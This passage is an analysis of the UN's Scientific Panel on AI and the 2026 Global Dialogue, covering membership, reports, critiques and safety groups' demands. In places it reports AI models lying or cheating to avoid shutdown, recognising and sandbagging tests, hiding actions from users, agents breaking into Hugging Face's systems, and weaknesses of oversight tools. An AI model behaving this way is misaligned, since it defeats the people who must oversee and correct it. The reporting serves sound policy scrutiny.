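Eight days later the General Assembly appointed all 40 for three years, by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

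The United States had asked for the recorded vote, although it had let the Assembly create the Panel without one six months earlier. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. American scientists still joined the Panel. But the Panel cannot demand information, and most of the companies it needs to hear from are in the United States, whose government opposes the Panel.

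Ukraine objected to only one of the 40 names, the Russian nominee Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. It abstained on all 40 because governments voted on the whole list at once. At the same meeting, China asked the new members to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue", and the United Kingdom asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

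### The members

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The table sorts the members by nationality into the UN's five regional groups, using the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

| Regional group | Members | Examples |
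|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States | 15 | Sonia Livingstone (United Kingdom), children's rights; Mark Coeckelbergh (Belgium), philosophy of technology |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | Leslie Teo (Singapore), language models for South-East Asia; Bilal Mateen (Pakistan), digital health |
| Africa | 8 | Vukosi Marivate (South Africa), data science; Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde), AI and coasts |
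| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Teresa Ludermir (Brazil), neural networks; Loreto Bravo (Chile), data science |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), AI's effects on society; Piotr Sankowski (Poland), algorithms |

Counting members by nationality makes the Panel look more geographically dispersed than it is. Eight members hold posts at American universities. Among them, Korolova and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal are at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran is at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis is at Washington University in St. Louis. They may know their home countries' needs well, but the nationality limit does little to reduce the weight of American research institutions on the Panel.

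Most members are academics. Four work mainly at large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. No member lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Panel has written about models from both.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is the most cited researcher in his field. He founded the AI institute Mila and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She is best known for her work on press freedom and disinformation, and she backed a call for AI red lines before she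 joined the Panel.

Apart from Bengio, two members' biographies mention safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Qinghua Lu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, contributes to national and international work on AI safety. Nickel leads research at Meta on aligning frontier AI. About a quarter of the members work on ethics, responsible AI, rights or the effects of AI on society. These subjects overlap with safety, but researchers in them usually study harms from systems already in use. None of the 40 biographies includes a post at any of the six safety groups active at the UN.

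### Procedure

Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else about their work for the Panel. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Safety researchers and AI companies can give their views this way, but the Panel chooses whom to consult.

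No government or UN official signs off on the Panel's findings. The UN's digital office coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from ITU and UNESCO, and three people at the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. The drafters answer to the Panel on substance.

The Panel has to inform policy without prescribing it, and it has interpreted this rule loosely. In its first report, it wrote that AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little supervision) were a change that "demands action". It also wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. It did not recommend a ban, a licence or a capability threshold.

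The panel's members were equally flexible about the subjects they could cover. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as covering the "state, risks and capabilities of AI", and its FAQ calls it an "early-warning system". Governments had cut capabilities and early warnings from the drafts, but the cuts had little practical effect. The members did respect the ban on military subjects, leaving out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological risks that belong to the military domain.

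### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had very little time to write its preliminary report. Its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the Panel, and had to finish before the Global Dialogue in July. They held one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, and published the report on 1 July. Their next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*.

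The report has 58 pages, 18 of which set out findings in seven domains.

| Domain | Pages (approximate) | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | 4 | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting autonomously, and evaluation has not kept up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Tools built for one task bring real gains where staff and infrastructure can support them |
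| The economy | 1.5 | Gains depend on investment in skills and data, and it is unclear who will receive them |
| Security, systems and environment | 2.5 | AI is developing faster than people can reduce its risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Regulators need to address how persuasive systems work as well as what they produce |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2.5 | AI serves few languages well, and people rely on chatbots for mental health advice ahead of the evidence |
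| Management and governance | 2.5 | Governments have to act before they have all the evidence |

#### Deception and loss of control

The Panel says a system is deceptive if it "systematically misleads humans or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities". It wrote that examples are becoming more common in practice, and cited models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. It added that models may recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can deceive and recognise tests could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, leading its developer to release a model more dangerous than the results suggested.

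The evidence for this is uneven. The Panel states in its summary that the cases of models breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratories, where researchers often design situations to provoke such behaviour. Its main citation on lying to avoid shutdown is a survey from 2024, which is old for this field. The survey establishes that models can behave this way, but it gives little evidence of how often current models do so in ordinary use.

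The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. Existing oversight cannot reliably catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims or secretly pursues its own goals. The Panel also linked the risk to the use of AI to build AI. Developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and produce systems that outsmart the people supervising them. The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

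#### Safeguards and concentration

The safeguards the Panel describes all have gaps. One safeguard is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this helps only if the written reasoning matches what the model is actually doing. Researchers can also train a second program to detect signs of dishonesty inside a model, but outsiders need deeper access than companies usually give them. Governments can collect reports of incidents after release, though nobody can monitor every copy of a model that anyone can download. Since no outside body tests AI models as regulators test medicines and aircraft, the Panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

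The members reported other measures of concentration besides the American and Chinese shares of computing power. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. Companies produced 91% of notable models. A single supplier holds at least 80% of the market at several stages of making AI chips.

This concentration matters for safety because most governments cannot build or inspect the systems their citizens use. It also matters to developing countries because a supplier could withdraw their access. Safety groups and development groups can therefore agree about concentration, even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

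#### How sure the Panel is

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to agree with every point. Ressa told reporters that the members had been cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report uses no standard confidence scale, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether the members were more certain about deception than about jobs.

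They did list seven examples of areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, employment, environmental effects and the use of AI to create biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, most likely because of how the Panel worded its warning. It wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, which is much easier to support than a forecast that they will escape control.

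The co-chairs' public statements went further than the report. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. The report refers to "catastrophic outcomes", but its main text never discusses human extinction.

### Shared sources with the International AI Safety Report

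Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the assessment that Britain commissioned after its 2023 summit. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN report also covers subjects such as crop forecasts and translation into African languages. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed a broad UN report and a separate, faster one on advanced AI. The two current reports are similar to that proposal, except that the UN's is also fast and Bengio helps to lead both.

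The Scientific Panel cited the 2026 edition of the safety report seven times. It drew on the report for the speed of progress, the dependence of safety on developers' goodwill, AI that diverges from human goals, the misuse of open models and the weakness of existing governance. The panel also took from the report the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act well but may get it too late. That dilemma became the central message of the UN report's launch.

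The two reports agree on the main risks partly because the Panel relied on the earlier safety report, so the Panel's report is not independent confirmation of it. The Panel's bibliography names three authors for the safety report, and only Bengio is on the Panel. That list is shortened, so the full overlap may be larger.

For more specific claims, the Panel often went to the original research, and much of it came from people who work on AI safety:

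- Its source on models that recognise tests is a paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research.
- Its estimate of how quickly AI agents are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.
- On the lack of reliable ways to keep control of autonomous systems, it cited a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

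These citations are better evidence of influence than most of what safety groups have achieved at the UN, because a reader can trace each claim to a particular paper. Apollo asked the UN for an observatory in 2024 and did not get one, but two years later a UN body used research by Apollo's director to explain to governments why tests can mislead them. The researchers did not need accreditation or a meeting with a diplomat for this, although it surely helped that some of the Panel's members already knew the field.

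### The September brief on loss of control

In July the Panel said it might write short briefs on the environment, child safety, governance and several other subjects. It released its first brief on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

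Bengio explained the incident using three conditions that researchers believed could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

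The Panel took two explanations seriously, and both could be true. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better barriers would prevent a repeat. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, better barriers may work only until agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

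Under the Panel's definition, people have lost control of an AI system when it acts on its own and they can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut it down. People stopped the agents in this case, so the incident is stronger evidence that the conditions for losing control can arise than that anyone would lose it permanently. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

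The brief also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security". The phrase is striking because collective security is the Security Council's job, and the Panel's scientists have no power to recommend policy. For practical measures, the Panel looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which already use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Safety groups had been asking governments for much the same measures.

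### Disputes over the Panel's independence

Three weeks before the preliminary report came out, Tony Oweke analysed the Panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argued that a scientific body needs both credibility and political support, because people stop believing its findings if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore the findings if they have no role at all.

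The UN panels on climate change and biodiversity manage this tension through formal procedures. Governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while the scientists control the assessment itself. Oweke pointed out that the AI panel has much less of this structure. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it and a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would write its procedures.

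He also identified three weaknesses. The yearly schedule leaves less time for outside review, and thematic briefs get even less scrutiny than annual reports. He doubted that governments could keep the Panel free of industry influence when four members work for large American technology companies. Governments had also not wanted the UN's digital office to run the secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The office now coordinates the secretariat with help from other agencies.

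The Panel made its strongest statement on loss of control in a brief, which was an "advance unedited version". Waiting for the 2027 report would have allowed a more thorough review, but it would have left governments without a scientific account of the incident for months. Publishing early was probably the better choice for an event this serious, as long as the Panel returns to the incident in the full report.

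#### Does it favour the safety field?

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. These priorities, they wrote, matched the research of some of the Panel's best-known members. They did not question anyone's integrity, but wanted the Panel to explain how it had chosen its subjects. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she did not oppose the idea of having one.

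The report's contents only partly support them. Of the eight headline findings in its second chapter, two are mainly about measuring and controlling advanced AI, four are about who builds AI and who benefits from it, and two are about information and human rights. The domain that covers security, energy use and electronic waste gets about two and a half pages, and rights and democracy get three. People with a background in AI safety are also far from a majority of the panel's members.

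The charge is stronger when applied to emphasis. The report's first finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and the UN's page for the report describes inadequate safeguards as its "central warning". The Panel then chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief. Ressa's expertise is in a different field from Bengio's, but her public statements about the danger have been at least as strong as his, so her presence balances this emphasis less than her career might suggest.

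Some of this has an innocent explanation. In September, governments were discussing a swarm of AI agents that had attacked a company, and a scientific panel would have looked strange if it had focused on farming instead. But this does not explain the July report, and the Panel has not published the account of its choices that Tucker and colleagues asked for.

They also noticed that the Panel criticised developers for testing their own models but itself relied on evidence from developers. This objection is fair on cybersecurity, where much of the discussion depends on Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model. It is less fair on the estimate of how fast agents are improving, because that comes from METR, which does not build models.

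#### Are interests and politics diluting it?

Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests. The Panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose the amounts they gave or any conditions. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a committee to review them.

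The report's discussion of open-source AI shows why this matters. It mentions models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Sberbank. Nickel works for Meta, Barral for Google and Neznamov for Sberbank, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. Most surveys of the subject would include Meta's and Alibaba's models, so there is no reason to assume that anyone promoted an employer. But readers cannot find out who drafted the passage or whether those members recused themselves.

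Governments do not seem to have weakened the Panel's findings on risk. The Panel named the United States and China when it described the concentration of computing power, and it criticised the leading companies' safeguards without obvious softening. It was more diplomatic about elections, describing robocalls that imitated a "sitting Head of State" without naming the country, and identifying Romania, which annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote.

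Disagreement among the members is harder to detect. The Panel's task includes documenting scientific disputes, but Tucker and colleagues found that the report understated them. Requiring broad agreement can remove a warning that a minority thinks is justified, or hide objections to a warning that stays in. Without minority opinions or records of the discussions, outsiders cannot tell which has happened more often.

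Governments can also put pressure on the Panel without changing the text. They make up most of its known donors, will decide in 2027 whether it should continue, and will appoint its next members when the current terms end in February 2029.

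## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its written submissions

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue, which outside groups could enter much more easily than the Scientific Panel. The Panel had 40 seats, all for individuals, but any organisation could send the Dialogue a written submission and apply to attend. Participants in the Dialogue could not adopt any decisions, but it gave safety groups a chance to put their demands to most of the world's governments at once.

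### Preparing for Geneva

The President of the General Assembly appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, to lead the first Dialogue. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) saw the choice as an effort to move attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. That description fits El Salvador better than Estonia, which belongs to the EU and so had a say in its AI law.

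The co-chairs spent six months preparing. From January 2026 they held consultations by theme and by region, some online, and asked for written input by 30 April, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Respondents filled in a form with numbered questions. One question, which appears in the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), was what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success. Answers were limited to 300 words, which is enough to name a few demands but not to defend them.

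The Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

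"Safety" is a broad heading, so the ranking may be less encouraging for safety groups than it looks. One respondent may have meant protecting children from chatbots, and another losing control of an AI system. The ranking also shows that decision-makers had different priorities from nearly everyone else.

Stakeholders could speak to the co-chairs at an informal consultation on 18 March. MAP-AI, a project of Indian and international digital rights groups, asked there for a focus on countries outside the rich world. The meeting is less well documented than the call for written input, because the UN put the written submissions on the Dialogue's website. What safety groups said on 18 March can mostly be found only if they published their own statements.

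According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants had to register separately to attend and to speak. Registration closed on 25 June, as Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* had announced, and the secretariat then considered only exceptional requests. People who signed up to speak had to wait for a message confirming their slot.

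Stakeholders could also apply, by 28 May, to co-chair one of the four thematic discussions with a government. The United Nations wanted senior representatives for the role. It was probably the best position open to an outsider, because the thematic co-chairs summed up their session and reported its main points to López and Tammsaar. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, co-chaired the safety discussion with Paula Bogantes Zamora, a minister from Costa Rica. The Partnership is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded, and it works on responsible AI in general rather than on catastrophic risk.

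### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The EEAS may have counted registrations, or people who came for other events that week.

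There appears to be no official count of how much speaking time stakeholders got. After the opening ceremony and an hour on the Scientific Panel's report, the organisers scheduled two hours for government statements and one hour for a plenary with stakeholders, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Stakeholders therefore had at most a third of those three hours.

The four themes were opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. The organisers scheduled the first two discussions for the same two hours on the first afternoon, so one-person delegations had to choose between them. The safety discussion took up most of the second morning. Later that day, participants went over the main messages from the thematic sessions in a plenary called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

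Stakeholders had a larger share of the speaking turns in the safety discussion than in the plenary. The organisers alternated between governments and others, and the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* contains floor statements from ten governments and eleven other speakers. But two of the eleven spoke for parts of the UN itself, and others came from an accounting firm, a standards body and a cable manufacturer. All of these count as stakeholders, so campaigners made fewer than half of the statements.

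Only two of the eleven mainly work on the dangers of advanced AI. One spoke for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and the other was the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. The co-chair also called a speaker from an organisation listed in the transcript only as "AI safety", but nobody came forward. The organisation could be AI Safety Connect or any of several groups with similar names. About ten of the speakers on the list were missing when their turn came.

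The session's title also limited the discussion. Governments had combined "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with the "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", meaning whether countries with different rules can use each other's tests, definitions and records. A facilitator opened by comparing interoperability to travel adapters, and many speakers stayed on interoperability, spending much more time on how regulators could understand each other than on what a model might do if nobody could stop it.

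The lead writer of the safety report was the clearest exception, telling delegates that evidence from laboratories and real incidents meant nobody could now dismiss the risks of frontier AI as speculation. The writer called keeping powerful agents under human control an "urgent and persistent problem", because researchers still understand so little about how these systems work inside. The writer asked governments only to take the evidence seriously, which fits a report that assesses science and does not recommend policy.

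### What the safety groups asked for

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that works on several emerging technologies, raised concerns in its written submission about how much people let AI systems do on their own. It argued that once an organisation gives a system a certain level of autonomy, staff build their routines around it and lose the habit of doing the work themselves, so that autonomy becomes harder to take back each year. CFG asked the Dialogue to commission a working note on whether future generations could reverse such choices.

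It also asked governments to treat the concentration of computing power as something to govern. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, ASML alone supplies the machines for printing the finest circuits, and Nvidia controls most of the market for AI chips. A law about how hospitals or banks use AI does not affect these companies. This is a good argument, but it was awkward to bring to the Dialogue, which had no power over chip makers. The request for a working note was more realistic, and the Scientific Panel could write one as a thematic brief.

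Concordia AI focused on agents, telling the session that an agent's mistake can cause severe harm before anyone has time to intervene. It argued that safety standards should therefore become stricter as agents become more autonomous, as they do for self-driving cars. It also wanted all countries to help draw up red lines. As its main evidence of progress, it cited a meeting in Singapore in May where 100 experts agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Some of these are already practical, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Others, especially those on how to govern many agents working together, are still research problems.

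The Future Society made related requests at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, part of a series of meetings on AI policy. The Future Society (2026) reports that it held private discussions there on how diplomats could agree on "measurable and enforceable" red lines and what institutions would need in order to prevent serious AI incidents.

The table compares these groups' requests with those of other participants. The Future Society's requests come from its own publications, and those of the Partnership on AI, Concordia AI, individual governments and Qinghua Lu come from the safety discussion.

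| Demand | Safety groups and the Partnership on AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Partnership on AI: outside evaluation and verification of what companies disclose | France: evaluation before release; Latvia: testing of high-risk uses throughout their life |
| Incident reporting | The Future Society: stronger institutions for serious incidents | OECD: its existing reporting framework; Costa Rica: reports that other countries can use |
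| Capability thresholds | The Future Society: measurable thresholds for red lines; Concordia AI: stricter standards as autonomy grows | Qinghua Lu, Scientific Panel member: no deployment above a risk threshold that governments set |
| Red lines | The Future Society: enforceable ones; Concordia AI: ones that all countries help to draw | Global South Alliance: agreed definitions |
| New institution | Partnership on AI: closer links between existing bodies | Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence: a binding international instrument with minimum standards |
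| Capacity-building | Future of Life Institute: figures on unequal access, no request | Pakistan: shared tools and expertise for testing models |

Independent evaluation had the broadest support. France and Latvia supported it, Brazil asked for independent audits, and Finlay recalled that the Secretary-General had called for common baselines for frontier systems and methods to verify them. Lu went beyond the Scientific Panel's mandate by telling the session that governments should block any system whose risk exceeded their threshold.

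Some of the boldest requests came from outside the safety field. Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards, and an EU data protection official wanted the same basic safety rules everywhere, as in civil aviation. Concordia AI and the Partnership on AI asked for less. A safety group that presents itself as a helpful expert may prefer modest requests, but it could have asked for more in the Dialogue without looking extreme.

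The demand for red lines also brought together groups that wanted different things, and they can agree on the phrase only until someone has to list what it covers. The Global South Alliance meant uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or social well-being. A group like The Future Society also includes abilities that nobody should build into a model.

### The Future of Life Institute's message to diplomats

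The Future of Life Institute, the best-known safety group at the UN, published its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) on 26 June, ten days before the Dialogue. The five-page sheet lists facts for government delegations under the Dialogue's four themes and contains no policy demands.

Under safety, the institute reported that AI agents have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person almost 17 hours, up from almost 6 hours in September 2025. The estimate comes from METR, which considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but the institute left out that warning. It also listed 44 documented cases in which AI agents acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved deception to hide what the agent had done.

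About half of the facts fall under the other three themes, and many of these facts concern developing countries. AI forecasts of the monsoon helped 38 million Indian farmers, according to the institute. In one test, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

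On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to a version of its Mythos model, after several companies reported that they could get around its safeguards, and Anthropic had to take the model offline. The institute listed this as a safety risk. It would also have worried almost any diplomat from a country without its own leading AI company, who could read it as proof that a foreign government can switch off a tool their country uses.

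The Future of Life Institute writes differently for Americans. Its website summarises its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan as measures to "protect the presidency from AI loss-of-control", keep AI free of ideological agendas and protect American workers. Its fact sheet for the UN does not use the words "loss of control" or "extinction". It describes cases of disobedient agents, which make a similar point in less alarming terms, and emphasises fairness between countries rather than national power.

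This looks like ordinary lobbying. The facts in the two versions are compatible, and the institute's wider campaign includes a call for an international framework to spread the benefits of AI and reduce its global risks. But the institute left that call out of the fact sheet. A list of facts is easier for a diplomat to use, since borrowing a statistic does not mean endorsing a campaign. The disadvantage is that nobody can check whether governments adopted the institute's wording, because it did not propose any.

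### How far the demand for incident reporting got

Shared reporting of AI incidents is a good demand to trace because it is specific and several kinds of organisation made it. They want anyone who learns that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm to record it in a form that regulators in other countries can use, so that the same failure doesn't happen again elsewhere.

Proposals for international tracking of AI incidents predate the Dialogue. In 2024, Apollo Research asked the UN for a body to track incidents, and The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists a report that argues for cross-border incident systems. Several submissions raised the idea in 2026. The OECD (2026) offered governments its common reporting framework, and CCG and GNI (2026), the two organisations behind MAP-AI, asked for shared frameworks. CCG and GNI wanted safety work to cover more than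 the risks of frontier AI, so they probably did not copy the request from a safety group.

In the safety discussion on 7 July, before anyone spoke from the floor, Bogantes proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of things countries could make compatible before the 2027 Dialogue: terminology, risk categories, documentation, incident reports and methods for testing AI in many languages. She did not ask countries to adopt the same laws.

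An adviser from the United Arab Emirates then explained that several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but companies have no general legal duty to report to them, and the organisations do not recognise each other's findings. When a system fails in one country, nothing ensures that regulators in others hear about it in time to prevent a repeat.

Others supported incident reporting but wanted to report different things:

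- Latvia wanted reports on corrupted training data. Developers gathering text for a European language model had needed to remove millions of articles from a disinformation network, and they had no channel for warning anyone else.
- India's Centre for Responsible AI wanted a system that ordinary people could use, with clear duties for each organisation that had helped to build or run the AI.
- Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted reports to include who had suffered the harm, so that investigators could find patterns of discrimination and victims could get a remedy.

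A safety researcher would probably add near misses, such as an agent that tried to hide its actions and failed. Almost any of these systems would cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which the Scientific Panel examined in September, but they might all exclude an agent that deceived its developer during a private test, because no member of the public was harmed. Governments could therefore agree on "incident reporting" without collecting the information safety groups most want.

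The demand still came up at the end of the session. Finlay included incident reporting in her five main points, as part of the disclosure that would help people trust AI. Bogantes said shared mechanisms could help "lessons from failures in one jurisdiction prevent repeated harms elsewhere". Her sentence closely follows the Emirati adviser's argument, so the adviser is a more likely source than any written submission. Bogantes had also raised the subject before the adviser spoke.

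López and Tammsaar published their summary in September, about two months later. The UN's digital office lists its four areas of "emerging convergence" in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI has great promise for development, but countries have to weigh it against the risks and build real capacity.
2. Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills remain, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
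3. Governments should protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

The list does not include incident reporting, independent evaluation, red lines, capability thresholds or human control of advanced AI. A supporter of incident reporting could argue that the fourth point covers it, because Bogantes had listed it as part of interoperability, but a government that dislikes the idea could ignore that reading. A mention elsewhere in the summary would matter less than a place among the four points, because it would record what some speakers wanted and not where the co-chairs saw agreement.

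The first two points are close to what governments had ranked first in the written consultation. Safety, which most other groups had ranked first, appears mainly as the protection of children and as a general reference to risk. The co-chairs may have reported the areas where the fewest governments would object. They acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Human rights and development groups had also tried to influence the summary. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* set out points they thought the summary should recognise.

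At least three governments, an Indian research centre and both chairs of the session on safety supported incident reporting. The co-chairs' summary still left it out of the four areas of convergence, even though such summaries are the easiest kind of UN text to influence.

### Was the format too large and too scripted?

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had already warned in January against "two days of scripted national statements". It called for a process that would run through the first two Dialogues and produce six specific outcomes, one of them on evaluating frontier AI. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) and five other digital rights groups asked for direct exchange between governments, companies and civil society, with a narrow agenda that included red lines.

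The safety discussion partly justified their fears. The first panel had 25 minutes for five speakers. The moderator, Virginia Dignum, cut off a member of the Scientific Panel who was about to explain which groups suffer most from fragmented rules, and later apologised for having to interrupt everyone. A speaker from the UN's postal agency was starting to describe what the agency had done when the microphone went dead mid-sentence. Most of the floor speakers read prepared texts and did not reply to one another.

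The organisers tried to make the morning less formal by asking everyone to turn to a stranger, spend four minutes agreeing on one priority for the co-chairs, and hand it in on a sticky note on the way out. This was more of a conversation than most of the morning, but nobody can trace what happened to the notes.

More fundamentally, Aneja and Gupta objected that the discussion added little, because researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms that speakers described. The Dialogue could not turn that evidence into obligations or hold anyone responsible. In their view, speakers seldom named the companies and governments behind particular harms and largely avoided surveillance and war. The United States was also absent or only marginally involved, although its companies build many of the systems under discussion.

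The usual reply is that the Dialogue was meant instead to include the countries that earlier AI initiatives had left out. ITU presented it as a correction because every government had an equal seat and developing countries were more than observers. A small meeting of the countries that already understand frontier AI might have produced a more precise text, but it would have excluded most of the people affected by the results.

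Pakistan's statement shows what the excluded countries could add. Its representative argued that a few states and companies were setting safety standards that the rest of the world would have to accept, so the standards would be "exported rather than shared". The representative also said "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and asked for help with testing models as part of safety. This request connects capacity-building, the governments' first priority, with the safety groups' demand for independent evaluation. It suggests that safety groups need not treat the two as rival subjects.

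Inclusion is a good reason for the guest list but a weaker one for three-minute speeches, because the UN could involve just as many countries through smaller meetings where people answer each other. Aneja and Gupta suggested regional meetings with their own funding and a lasting role in setting priorities. Such meetings might also have helped Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI, who could not get a visa in time and had to send a colleague to read the centre's statement.

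The Dialogue decided nothing because governments had removed the promise of a negotiated declaration from Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Better discussions could have produced a more useful summary, but it still would not have been binding.

### The second Dialogue

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs again come from a small developing country and a rich one that is strong in technology. South Korea has more experience with AI safety than Estonia did, because it co-hosted the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where leading developers promised to set risk thresholds for their models.

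The meeting will run back-to-back with the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and development. This may bring in more development officials and could shift the agenda further towards capacity-building. Moving from Geneva to New York will help organisations that already have staff near the missions there.

Williams and Cha also have a harder job than the previous co-chairs. Besides running the event, they have to lead the consultations on "common understandings" for the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. This means they need governments to accept a text, even a weak one, whereas López and Tammsaar could describe a disagreement without resolving it.

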